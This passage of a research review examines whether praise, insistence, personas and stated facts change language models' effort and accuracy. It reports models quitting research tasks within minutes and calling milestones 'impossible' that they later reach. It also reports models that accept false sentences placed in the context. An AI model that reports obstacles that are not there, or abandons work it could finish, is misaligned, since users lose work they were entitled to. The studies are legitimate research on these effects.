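The mathematician Thomas Bloom, quoted in The Decoder, attributes the success to persistence. Bloom suspects that a person would have tried the natural approach, seen it fail and moved on, "while the AI does not get discouraged". That seems at odds with the AES refusals, but here the model had been told not to stop. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that most of the prompt is "scaffolding" to get the model to put in the effort.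 Sutherland also thinks that people spend less time on problems with a reputation for being hard, which helps keep them unsolved. A model trained on what those people wrote could have picked up the same habit.

The two cases differ in almost everything except that a person insisted on a hard goal.

| | AES messages | Cycle double cover prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | One phrase, "highly inteligent [sic] model" | None |
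| Claim about the problem | Models "tend to think it is impossible" | A complete proof exists |
| Demand for persistence | Keep the target, reject easy results | At least eight hours, return only with a proof |
| Search strategy | Harness rewritten by the model to seek novel ideas | Varied approaches, separated agents, hostile checks |
| Compute | A billion output tokens | Up to 64 agents for just under an hour |
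| Comparison run | None reported | None reported |

Even many more such successes would not show which of these ingredients matters. If a company put the same insistent wording into every prompt, every proof it published would come with that wording, whether or not it helped. We would also need to know how often the wording failed. Bloom remarks that the big AI companies attack many open problems at once and report only the successes. When OpenAI announced ten further proofs at under $2,000 each, Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, noticed that the company didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution.

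### Models that overrate themselves

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately had them try. Every model predicted more successes than it achieved, which is evidence that models don't generally underrate their abilities.

In a second experiment, the researchers offered each model nine coding contracts in a row, paying a dollar for each success and taking a dollar for each failure. They chose the tasks so that the model could do about half of them. Even after seeing its own failures, every model still predicted success more than half the time at the end. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did become more selective, accepting about half the contracts by the fifth one, although its stated estimates had fallen much less. GPT-4.1 didn't change its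 estimates or decisions much, and made roughly no profit.

In a third experiment, on longer software tasks with up to 70 tool calls, the researchers asked for a new estimate after every call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which their makers have since replaced. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning in the first two experiments.

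The models' decisions to accept or decline contracts were roughly rational given their estimates, which supports part of the case for encouragement, since a message that raised an estimate would probably change the decision too. But the change would have made these models' decisions worse, because they would have accepted more contracts that they were going to fail.

These results and the AES refusals are compatible if a model's estimate of its own ability depends heavily on what people have written about that kind of task. People write about routine programming as doable and about AES as unbreakable, so a model that absorbed both attitudes would overrate itself at routine programming and underrate itself at AES problems.

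A November 2026 study, *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, complicates this division. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, the model that proved the cycle double cover conjecture. They had it list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and give a probability for each. They then removed problems that were already solved or not clearly stated, which left 87. The model's forecasts for these averaged 62%, which implies about 54 solutions. It found nine in a campaign of nearly three weeks.

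So a model can also be badly overconfident about unsolved problems when it chooses them itself. Its forecasts did carry some information, since a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure 71% of the time, and the model solved three of the eight problems it had given an 80% to 89% chance of solving. But it often mistook a plausible reduction for a nearly finished proof.

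The way the problems were selected limits what the result can show about giving up. The list contains only conjectures that the model rated at 50% or more, so it would have left out any the model underrated. Even a model whose guesses were too high as often as too low would look overconfident on a list picked for high guesses, though this probably doesn't fully explain a gap between 62% and 10%. Khaitan and colleagues also excluded famous problems. Nobody has published the model's own forecast for the cycle double cover conjecture, or shown that the model would have declined without the prompt. OpenAI instructed it not to answer that the problem is open, which suggests that the company expected such a reply.

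It would therefore be wrong to treat overconfidence and early stopping as opposites.

 A model can forecast success before it starts and still stop within minutes once its first attempts fail.

### Telling a model that a task is hopeless

Researchers can also test the chain by discouraging a model. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) put short prefixes in front of a varied set of tasks and compared the results with the same tasks without a prefix. One prefix said that the task was "likely too difficult for you" and that there was no point in trying hard. With this prefix, the five models wrote shorter answers, and a language model judge scored the answers lower for effort and overall performance. Given a choice of two tasks, the models also strongly avoided the one with this prefix. Encouraging prefixes raised the models' stated motivation but had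 mixed effects on their work.

This is direct evidence that a low estimate supplied by the user can reduce effort, but weaker evidence about doubts a model forms by itself. The prefix also came close to an instruction to be lazy, which a model could follow without any change in self-assessment. All five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were old when the study appeared in March 2026.

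Sai (2026) tested a subtler kind of discouragement in a June pilot, *When Math Models Think a Problem Is Unsolved*. Sai gave a very small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, 20 solvable problems and varied only the description around them. The model got 60% right with a neutral description and 45% when the text said that the problem might be open or unsolved. When Sai asked for the final answer before the explanation, it got 55% right with either description.

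On 20 problems, the original gap amounts to three answers. Sai concludes that much of it came from the answer format and the software that extracted the answers, so the label had not clearly damaged the model's reasoning. That reading is sensible, but the second run doesn't quite prove it. A model that has to answer first can't reason in writing beforehand, and any doubt caused by the label might harm that written reasoning. The pilot is not good evidence that the word "unsolved" makes models worse at mathematics, and it provides almost no evidence about large models that work for hours.

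### Restarting a model that has stopped

The best recent evidence comes from experiments in which researchers tell a model to keep working after it stops. In *OpenFrontiers*, Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave seven models 40 research problems that people or AI systems had solved in 2026 and ten that were still open. The models had three hours per problem and, in the main condition, no web access. They had to produce proofs that a computer could check. The researchers removed lines that revealed whether a problem was solved.

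The Claude and GPT models used very little of their time when left to themselves. In the main condition, the median attempt lasted 0.3 minutes for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 1.7 for GPT-6-luna and 3.1 for GPT-6.1-sol. In a second set of runs, software resumed any session that ended early and sent the model a message with the time left, the state of the submission and some concrete work to try. The number of solved problems changed as follows.

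| Model | Free to stop | Resumed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 2 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-6-luna | 0 | 2 |
| Kimi-K3 | 2 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 | 0 |

The models that had stopped soonest gained the most, as the chain predicts. Yao and colleagues made only one attempt per problem in each condition, so a difference of one or two solutions could be chance, as the fall for GLM-5.3 suggests. The rise for GPT-6.1-sol is harder to attribute to chance. Its median attempt went from three minutes to the full three hours, so the gain came with much more computing. The resuming message, as the researchers describe it, contained no praise or claim that the model could solve the problem.

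More time was not enough for every model. Most of the resumed Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempts stalled. The model kept repeating that no progress was possible, and the software eventually ended the session. The problem files didn't mark which problems were open, so an explicit "unsolved" label can't be the whole cause of early stopping. The models may have recognised some problems as open, or judged them hopeless from the content alone.

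In *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, Kang, Gwon and Park (2026) studied how such judgements persist within a long run. They tested two open models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, on difficult computer security tasks with 16 graded milestones. Over 90% of ordinary runs ended because the model stopped with budget left. With reminders to continue and summaries replacing text that no longer fitted in the context window, the average number of milestones reached rose from 3.07 to 4.90 for DeepSeek and from 3.02 to 5.39 for MiMo. The gains shrank over time. DeepSeek added 1.57 milestones between turns 101 and 200, but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600.

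The summaries often contained the claim that some milestone was impossible. After reading such a summary, DeepSeek stopped again after 66 turns on average, compared with 116 after other summaries. This correlation alone doesn't show that the wording made DeepSeek stop sooner, because a run that was really stuck would also produce such a summary and then stop. But some of the claims were premature, since DeepSeek later reached the supposedly impossible milestone in 11% of cases and MiMo in 14%.

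Kang and colleagues then required the model to write "I have not yet found a way to achieve X" instead of "X is impossible", and to file the statement under unproven conclusions. On a subset of 21 tasks, with the rest of the method unchanged, DeepSeek averaged 6.65 milestones with this rule and 6.14 without it. The difference is small compared with the variation between tasks. Still, this experiment comes closest to isolating the first AES message, because it replaces a claim of impossibility with a more accurate statement and adds no praise.

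Pushing a model to continue does harm when it ought to stop. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tested agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, where some stages had failed prerequisites and the right decision was to halt. Under the ordinary instructions, GPT-6 Astra halted correctly in only 23% of these cases. An instruction that counted a justified stop as completing the task raised this to 79%, but when the model should have continued, the share of cases in which it did fell from 82% to 67%. A model that quits a research problem in three minutes may therefore still press on with a faulty analysis. Wording can shift the balance between stopping too early and continuing when it's wrong to, and a general plea to keep trying would probably make the latter more common.

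### A test that would isolate encouragement

None of these experiments separates encouragement from the extra work that comes with it. A test could do so by crossing two conditions. Half of the runs would include a statement such as "you are able to solve this", and half a neutral text of the same length. Within each half, some models could stop when they liked, while software would resume the others until they had used a fixed number of tokens. Let S(e, r) be the share of problems solved, where e is 1 with encouragement and 0 without, and r is 1 if the software resumes the model and 0 if it doesn't. The full effect of encouragement on a model that is free to stop is

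S(1, 0) − S(0, 0),

and its effect when stopping early is no longer possible is

S(1, 1) − S(0, 1).

If encouragement works only by keeping the model working, the first difference should be positive and the second close to zero. If both are positive, encouragement also improves how the model uses its time. Yao and colleagues have in effect measured S(0, 1) − S(0, 0), which was five problems out of 40 for GPT-6.1-sol. The two values with encouragement are missing.

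Researchers would need to test praise, a claim about ability and a claim that a solution exists in separate groups, with the same harness, tools and number of agents. The problems should have solutions that the model hasn't seen and that a computer can check. Some should appear both under their famous names and in disguise, to test whether a problem's reputation matters. False versions of the same problems would show whether encouragement merely makes a model more likely to offer bad proofs. The researchers would record the model's estimate before it starts, the time of its first stop, and its correct and incorrect claims of success, and publish every run.

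Such a test would need about 200 attempts in each group to detect a rise in the success rate from 10% to 20% by the usual statistical standards. At $2,000 an attempt, the upper figure for OpenAI's ten proofs, two groups would cost $800,000. At the price of the AES attack, they would cost $40 million. Small open models are far cheaper, and Kang and colleagues paid about $3 a run for DeepSeek. But the open models in Yao and colleagues' comparison gained little from being resumed, so a test on them could easily miss an effect that exists in the Claude and GPT models.

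## Whether praise raises accuracy on ordinary tasks

Most requests to a chat model take a single reply. A model that answers a school mathematics problem or a multiple-choice question about medicine has little opportunity to give up early, so praise would have to improve the answer in some way other than keeping the model working. Since 2023, researchers have tested this by adding a sentence to each question of a benchmark, a standard set of questions with known answers. The first tests showed impressive gains, but much of the improvement came from how the researchers calculated it. Later tests have mostly found small average changes in either direction.

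### The EmotionPrompt result

The best-known early test is by Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*. They wrote 11 sentences to add after a question, a method they called EmotionPrompt. One was "This is very important to my career", and another included "Believe in your abilities and strive for excellence." They tested these on six models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, using 45 tasks from two benchmarks. They reported a relative improvement of 8% on Instruction Induction and 115% on BIG-Bench, the harder benchmark.

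The 115% is the average of two very different gains. On the BIG-Bench scale, 0 is random guessing and 100 is a human expert. With task instructions written by people, the average score of the six models rose from 10.16 to 11.92, or 17%. With instructions written by software, it rose from 2.39 to 7.47, a gain of about five points that comes to 213% because the starting score was barely better than guessing.

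Both higher scores also come from the best of the 11 sentences, which Li and colleagues picked after seeing the results. Averaged over all 11, the score was 10.61 with human instructions, a gain of less than half a point, and 5.20 with software-written instructions. The 8% on Instruction Induction is also an average of best-of-11 gains. In the simplest condition on that benchmark, the average over all sentences was 51.98, compared with 51.65 for the original prompts, and GPT-4's score fell from 80.75 to 78.96.

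Several of the sentences also asked the model to check or explain its answer. One asked for a confidence score between 0 and 1, and another suggested taking a second look at the answer. The one that did best on BIG-Bench asked for a confidence score and the main reasons behind the answer. Even "Believe in your abilities" came after the question "Are you sure that's your final answer?" If such a sentence helps, the cause may be the checking or explaining rather than the encouragement.

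*A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (Vaugrante, 2024) tested emotional prompts, expert personas and three other techniques on six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Almost none of the techniques produced a statistically significant difference on reasoning benchmarks. The tests used subsets of questions double-checked by hand, so they could have missed a gain of a point or two, but they should have detected a large, general benefit.

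### Encouragement, provocation and criticism

If praise works by raising a model's confidence, a harsh sentence should help less or do harm. In *Boosting Self-Efficacy and Performance of Large Language Models via Verbal Efficacy Stimulations*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 sentences to compare three tones, with six sentences in each. The encouraging sentence about correct answers was "Your correct answer is much appreciated!", the provocative one was "Show me the right answer." and the critical one was "I'll be angry if you make more mistakes." They tested GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Vicuna, which were all already old when the study appeared, on 23 tasks.

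The table below shows the percentage of correct answers GPT-3.5 gave on the nine harder tasks. Each of the first three rows is an average over the six sentences of one tone.

| | Original prompt | Encouraging | Provocative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine tasks | 56.6 | 60.0 | 58.4 | 58.5 |
| Object tracking only | 20.4 | 33.4 | 41.0 | 36.3 |
| The other eight tasks | 61.1 | 63.3 | 60.6 | 61.3 |
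| Best of six sentences, all nine tasks | | 64.6 | 64.2 | 63.6 |

In the first row, every tone raises accuracy and encouragement raises it most, but much of the gain comes from one task, object tracking. In that task, seven people swap objects several times and the model has to work out who ends up with what. Without it, encouragement adds about 2.2 points, criticism adds 0.1 and provocation subtracts 0.6.

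The 2.2-point difference is not obviously luck, since the score with encouragement was higher on all eight remaining tasks. But LLaMA 2 did best with provocation instead. Chen and colleagues also didn't test a neutral sentence, so we can't tell whether GPT-3.5 responded to the encouragement or would have improved with any friendly extra line.

On object tracking, LLaMA 2 got 2.4% right with the original prompt and 14.5%, 13.2% and 11.6% with the three tones. Random guessing among the seven options would get about 14%, so with the original prompt LLaMA 2 was probably failing to give answers that the scoring software could read. The extra sentences seem to have raised its score from below chance to roughly chance, which isn't evidence that it got better at tracking objects.

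Chen and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to rate its own ability to do the tasks. Encouragement raised these ratings fairly steadily, while criticism tended to lower them. Criticism did not lower GPT-3.5's accuracy, however, which stayed about the same on eight tasks and rose by 16 points on object tracking.

### Choosing the best of several sentences

All three tones look much better in the last row of the table, with gains of seven or eight points. But that row uses only the highest-scoring of the six sentences for each task, which would inflate the result even if none of the sentences worked.

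Suppose that six sentences have no effect, and that the score with each is 60 on average but varies by luck with a standard deviation of 3 points (the numbers are invented). If μ is the average score and σ the standard deviation, the best of six will on average score about

μ + 1.27σ = 60 + 1.27 × 3 ≈ 63.8.

EmotionPrompt tests 11 sentences. Even if none of them has any effect, the best of the 11 will score about 1.59 standard deviations above the mean on average, which is 64.8 in this example. The original prompt is scored only once, so the best sentence appears to beat it by four or five points.

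In the GPT-3.5 results, choosing the best of six sentences raised the average for each tone by 4.6 to 5.8 points. The three best-of-six scores are so close that choosing the sentence seems to have mattered more than tone. A user couldn't get these scores, because the best sentence differs between tasks and finding it requires knowing the right answers.

The best sentence to add may depend on the question. To test this, researchers have to choose sentences using one set of questions and measure their effect on another. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, did this by training a small program to choose which of six emotions a user should express before each question. On new questions from five benchmarks, its choices did at least as well as the average result from using one emotion throughout, and often better. The gains were modest and may have little to do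 with emotion, since nobody tested whether a program choosing among six neutral rewordings would do as well.

### Politeness, and the difference between averages and single questions

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School (2025) tested politeness with far more repetition in *Prompting Science Report 1*. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, repeating each question 100 times with each wording. One version began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question."

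Neither saying "please" nor giving an order had a general advantage in this test. GPT-4o got about 45% of the questions right in a majority of attempts when the researchers said "please", and about 49% when they gave an order. The smaller model did better with "please", at about 43% compared with 37% for the order. Only the smaller model's difference was statistically significant, and it disappeared when the researchers required 90 or 100 correct answers out of 100 attempts.

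Single questions gave a very different picture. GPT-4o's accuracy on some of them differed by as much as 61 points in one direction and 63 in the other. If dᵢ is the difference in accuracy on question i, the average effect is

D = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₉₈) / 198,

and large differences with opposite signs cancel. A question with +61 and another with −63 average out at −1.

With 100 attempts per wording, such swings are too large to be sampling luck. They could explain why people trust a phrase that helped with one of their questions. But the phrase is as likely to hurt accuracy on the next question, and nobody can predict which will happen. Politeness may not be the cause, since two equally polite wordings might differ as much.

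In the same experiment, the benchmark's standard instructions included the line "You are a very intelligent assistant", which Meincke and colleagues kept in every condition. They also tried removing it and found no evidence of a noticeable change in average performance, though they give no figures for this check. The line comes close to a user telling a model that it is intelligent, but it also included an instruction to follow instructions directly.

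### Expert personas

An expert persona is an instruction to answer as a specialist, such as a doctor or a lawyer. Like praise, it attributes ability to the model, but it also assigns a role, which could affect the model's vocabulary and method.

*Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) found that expert personas could help with questions in the expert's own field, but lowered performance overall. In computer science and law, the best expert persona did better than no persona, but the average expert persona did worse. Neutral control personas had little effect. On a broad benchmark of academic subjects, personas did better the more education they had, from high school to college to graduate school. This suggests that models may answer worse when they play someone less educated, but it doesn't show that calling a model an expert makes it better than it normally is.

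Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested a persona on eight reasoning models using the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. In the minimal version, the model was given the question and asked for the answer. In the expert version, it was told that it was an LSAT instructor with a perfect score. In a third version, it was told to reply with only a letter. These are the percentages of correct answers for six of the models on 1,037 questions.

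| Model | Minimal | Expert | Letter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6 | 97.8 | 98.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2 | 93.3 | 93.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2 | 61.7 | 62.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7 | 57.9 | 56.6 |

The expert version also told the model to identify premises and conclusions, give a reason for eliminating each wrong answer, and confirm its choice. Any rise in scores therefore could not have been attributed to the persona alone. But the persona and these instructions together made no significant difference to any model's overall score.

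GPT-5 missed only about 12 questions with the minimal prompt, so it had little room to improve. The two small models at the bottom of the table had plenty of room but didn't improve either, although their answers varied too much for Ku to rule out a two-point effect. Ku could rule out a difference that large for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, both from 2025.

### Emotional wording in recent studies

In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, users expressed a feeling, such as happiness, fear or anger, before asking a question. On grade-school mathematics problems, a happy sentence raised the scores of four open models by 0.1 to 0.2 points. A sad sentence raised DeepSeek's score more than a happy one did. Rewording the problem itself in emotional language lowered scores by 1 to 8 points. On medical questions, strengthening the emotion, for example from "I am happy" to "I am extremely happy", made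 little further difference. Questions about social situations, where the user's mood might seem relevant, showed the largest gains and losses.

Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior*, tested encouragement directly, though only on GPT-4o mini. Its accuracy on factual questions rose from 0.91 to 0.93 with encouraging sentences written by people, and from 0.89 to 0.895 with sentences written by the model. The researchers ran no significance tests, and scores without any added sentence ranged from 0.89 to 0.93 across their comparisons, so a rise of 0.02 means little. The model-written encouragement had a clearer effect on tone. When GPT-4o mini compared pairs of replies, it judged the one that followed encouragement to be more positive 61 to 73% of the time.

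Praise did better in a study of writing. In *How Human Is AI?*, Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) had people use GPT-4o to draft a toy company's public statement about a safety problem and then ask twice for improvements. Some participants had to praise the model, and others had to blame it, express anger or stay neutral. Raters scored how much the text improved on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.70 with praise, 3.53 with anger, 3.32 with blame and 2.84 with a neutral tone. Praise and anger both scored higher than the neutral tone by a statistically significant margin.

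This is decent evidence that emotional feedback can change a draft in ways that readers like, but anger did nearly as well as praise. The participants also wrote their own messages, so those who had to show emotion may have described the draft's faults in more detail. Bernays and colleagues adjusted for message length, which only partly deals with this. A public statement has no correct answer, so the result isn't evidence about accuracy.

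### Asking for confidence or doubt

Instructions about how to reason can have larger effects than compliments. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, two opposite sets of instructions. One asked it to match its confidence to the strength of its reasoning, identify the relevant field and notice missing information. The other told it to express doubt at every step and add caveats even when fairly confident.

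| Benchmark | Matched confidence | No instruction | Constant doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 90.6 | 84.8 | 80.2 |
| University-level mathematics | 62.0 | 58.4 | 46.3 |
| Graduate-level science | 49.8 | 49.1 | 45.6 |

The differences from the version without instructions were statistically significant in mathematics but not in science. They are not evidence that telling a model it is good at mathematics helps, because the first set of instructions contained no praise and asked for confidence only where the reasoning was strong. Both sets told the model what to write while it worked, and Nyandwi and colleagues acknowledge that they changed several things at once. Constant caveats could lower accuracy just by interrupting the calculation.

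### Four explanations for the gains

The gains that did appear may come from association. In human writing, encouragement or an expert's name may tend to come before careful work, and a model could have learned the same pattern. The ranking of personas by education fits this explanation. Li and colleagues offer further support with their finding that words such as "confidence" and "success" had a large influence on the output of Flan-T5-Large, a small model. But a word can influence the output without making it more accurate, and their main analysis used a task of judging whether film reviews were positive, where positive words would matter anyway. Association also doesn't easily explain why provocation, criticism and anger sometimes work as well as praise, unless they too tend to come before careful work.

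An added sentence might also help by prompting a model to write a longer answer with more intermediate steps. Such steps certainly help. When Ku switched off the reasoning that GPT-5 writes before answering, its score fell from 98.8% to 95.5%. Newer models write these steps by default, which may be why an added sentence does nothing for them but sometimes helped early models. Longer answers can't explain every gain, though, because the drafts that improved most in the study by Bernays and colleagues were not significantly longer.

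The format of the answer probably explains more of the early gains than either of these. It also most simply explains why LLaMA 2 scored below chance in object tracking. An added sentence can lower a score by changing the format, as when critical sentences led GPT-3.5 to analyse a problem without giving a final answer. In the Wharton test, removing an instruction about how to format the answer cut the share of questions that GPT-4o got right all 100 times by about 9 percentage points, and the share for GPT-4o mini by 12. The politeness effects at that threshold were all much smaller.

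Chance remains a serious explanation for differences between prompts when the test is small. On a recent LSAT with 77 questions, the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 53.2% with the minimal prompt, 59.7% with the expert one and 70.1% with the letter-only one. This result was significant by the usual standard (p = 0.010), but the differences disappeared on the 1,037 questions. With eight models in the experiment, the chance that at least one would show such a result by luck was about 8%.

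Format, chance and choosing the best-performing sentence could together account for most of the large gains reported for praise. Praise may still help some older models slightly. For newer models, the evidence suggests an average effect on accuracy of at most one or two percentage points, though none of these experiments used a model released in the second half of 2026.

### What an adequate control sentence would be

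Most of these studies compare a question that has an extra sentence with the same question alone, so the difference includes the effect of adding any text at all, which can be large. In *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) looked for phrases in models' written reasoning that went with high confidence in the final answer. They then told nine models either to avoid these phrases or to use them. Both instructions raised Qwen3's accuracy, from 0.759 with neither to 0.826 when it was told to avoid the phrases and 0.815 when it was told to use them.

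Either of these opposite instructions, tested alone, would have seemed to raise accuracy by about six points, but their results differed by one point. In seven of the nine models, both instructions moved accuracy in the same direction, up in some models and down in others.

A control for praise should be a sentence of similar length and form, in the same position, that doesn't mention ability, method or answer format. For example, the control for "You are very good at solving problems like this one" could be "You are now reading a problem from a longer list." A third group could read "You are very bad at solving problems like this one", to test whether the direction of the claim matters. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) used a similar design for tips, comparing offers of $1 to $1,000 for a perfect response with the sentence "I won't tip by the way." If the money mattered,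 scores should rise with the amount offered.

Because a single wording can change the answer to a question, each group needs several differently worded sentences, written before anyone sees a score. The researchers should compare the groups' average accuracy, record the length of each answer and accept correct answers in any readable format. To detect a rise from 60% to 62% by the usual statistical standards, they would need more than 9,000 independent answers in each group. Repeating a few questions many times is not enough, because the result might hold only for those questions.

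## How facts stated in a conversation change the next answer

A fact stated in a conversation can support one answer to a mathematics problem over another, whereas praise doesn't. If a user writes that Claude Fable 5 resolved the Jacobian conjecture, that statement supports changing the model's answer about whether the conjecture is open, and perhaps about whether language models can reason. How much the answer changes depends on what the model learned in training, how the user words the fact and what else is in the context window.

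### A stated fact against a trained answer

A model will normally give German as the official language of Austria, because its training made that by far the most likely reply. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, the user first writes that, according to the latest census, Tagalog is the most commonly spoken language in Austria. That statement makes Tagalog a more likely answer, even though the model's training still favours German. Whether the model should rely on the conversation or its training depends on the task. When summarising a news article, it should keep to the claims in the article, but when checking the article for errors, it should rely on what it learned in training.

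Early experiments gave conflicting results on whether models usually keep their trained answer or accept text that contradicts it. Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time, whereas Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that models accepted the contradicting text about 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) attributes the difference to the quality of the text. Longpre and colleagues had swapped a single name in an existing passage, so the rest of the passage still fitted the old answer. Xie and colleagues had used fluent passages written to support the new one.

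Jeripity Venkata then tested five newer models on 450 factual questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. When a false sentence such as "The director of this film is David Nutter" came directly before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When the model answered first and the user then said that a new source disagreed and stated the same false sentence, the rate fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5.

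The models could have followed the false sentences this often without believing them. A user who puts a sentence just before a question about it may well want an answer based on that sentence, as in a school comprehension exercise. A third experiment supports this reading. The models followed the document nearly every time when told to use only the document, but in 6 to 71% of cases, depending on the model, when told to use their own knowledge. Changing the instruction was therefore often enough to bring back the trained answer.

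Well-known facts were harder to override. In the second condition, Llama 4 Maverick accepted the false sentence 84.6% of the time for the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, and 53.8% for those with the most. All five models showed the same tendency. Well-known facts presumably appear much more often in training data, which would make a model more likely to keep the answer it learned there.

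A model's trained answer to "can you reason?" may be as hard to override as a famous fact, because post-training gives the model a lot of practice in describing itself. This is an extrapolation, since Jeripity Venkata asked only about matters of record. The facts a user offers as evidence that it can reason could also meet resistance. A model whose training ended before anyone resolved the Jacobian conjecture will have learned that it is open, so the news that Claude Fable 5 resolved it contradicts what the model learned, even before the question of reasoning comes up.

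Researchers have looked for the parts of a model where facts stated in the context compete with facts memorised in training, and have usually pointed to attention heads. These components bring information from earlier tokens into the calculation of the next one. Some heads seem mainly to promote what the context states, and others what the model memorised. However, *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites a finding by Li and colleagues that heads can switch between these roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. Adjusting one head is therefore unlikely to make a model rely consistently on either the user's statements or its training.

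### The same claim in different words

In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) turned 3,462 facts into falsehoods, such as "London is the capital of France", and worded each falsehood in 19 ways. They analysed the answers of 16 open models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, leaving out facts that the model had not known beforehand. A model counted as accepting the claim about France only if it then answered "yes" when asked about London and "no" when asked about Paris.

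Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" were more persuasive than average, as were formal language, appeals to an authority, emotional appeals and a tone suited to a small child. Hedges ("might be"), questions and reports of someone else's belief were less persuasive. If the same holds for claims about the model itself, "Remember that you can reason" should change more answers than "My brother believes you can reason", although neither gives any evidence.

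Some of this acceptance is probably compliance. "Suppose London is the capital of France" also scored above average, but a model that answers "yes" to that prompt is only following the supposition. A command to remember something may work the same way. Stating a fact plainly, without an instruction, is therefore a better test of whether the fact itself changed the answer.

Larger models generally accepted fewer falsehoods in the Llama and Gemma families, and post-training usually lowered acceptance too. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 followed almost every false sentence in Jeripity Venkata's first condition, so the largest models can still accept falsehoods. The two experiments asked their questions differently, and a model may be more likely to check the claim when asked whether Paris is the capital than when asked to name the capital.

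### Scoring the change

In its basic form, the score that Nguyen and colleagues use, the targeted persuasion score, is simply the rise in a chosen answer's probability when the text is added. Probabilities are awkward for combining several facts, though, because they can't exceed 1. Log-odds don't have this limit. The log-odds of a probability p are

ln(p / (1 − p)),

which is zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above it. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "can you reason?" 10% of the time, which is −2.20 in log-odds, and each of the user's three facts adds 1.0 (all these numbers are invented).

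| Facts in the window | Log-odds of "yes" | Probability of "yes" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.20 | 10% | 0 |
| One | −1.20 | 23% | 0.13 |
| Two | −0.20 | 45% | 0.35 |
| Three | +0.80 | 69% | 0.59 |

Each fact multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but the third raises the probability by 24 percentage points and the first by only 13. The score also depends on the starting probability. If the model had initially answered "yes" 70% of the time, the same three facts would have raised that to 98%, for a score of 0.28. A low score can therefore mean either that the facts were weak or that the model already usually answered "yes".

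If the user removes the three facts, the log-odds fall by 3.0, back to their starting value of −2.20, and the probability returns to 10%. The starting value comes from the weights and the question, which the facts did not change.

### Whether the evidence adds up

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested a more careful version of this sum on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They showed it up to 128 examples of an assistant answering yes-or-no questions in character, for instance as someone who believes that life has no meaning. Then they measured how likely the model was to answer a new question in the same character. They also pushed the model towards or away from the character by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, a method called steering. Their formula for the log-odds is

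b + a·m + γN^(1−α)

where b is the starting value, m is the strength of the steering and N is the number of examples. The researchers fitted b and the constants a, γ and α to the model's answers.

The effects of the examples and the steering add together, as those of the facts do in the table. But the exponent 1 − α is below one, so each example adds less than the one before. With γ = 1 and α = 0.5 (again invented), three facts would add √3, or 1.73, instead of 3. The probability of "yes" would then rise from 10% to 39%, not 69%, and the user would need five facts to get it above 50%.

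Across five characters, the formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the real probabilities. This strongly supports adding up influences in log-odds, at least in small models. It supports the worked example less strongly, because an example of how to answer is different from a fact that gives a reason. Bigelow and colleagues also fitted the formula to averages over many questions, so it may do worse on any single one.

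Each fact can reasonably change the answer less than the one before it. Someone who has heard that Gemini resolved several Erdős problems should be less surprised to learn that GPT resolved the unit distance conjecture. The second fact gives them less new information about what language models can do than it would have alone.

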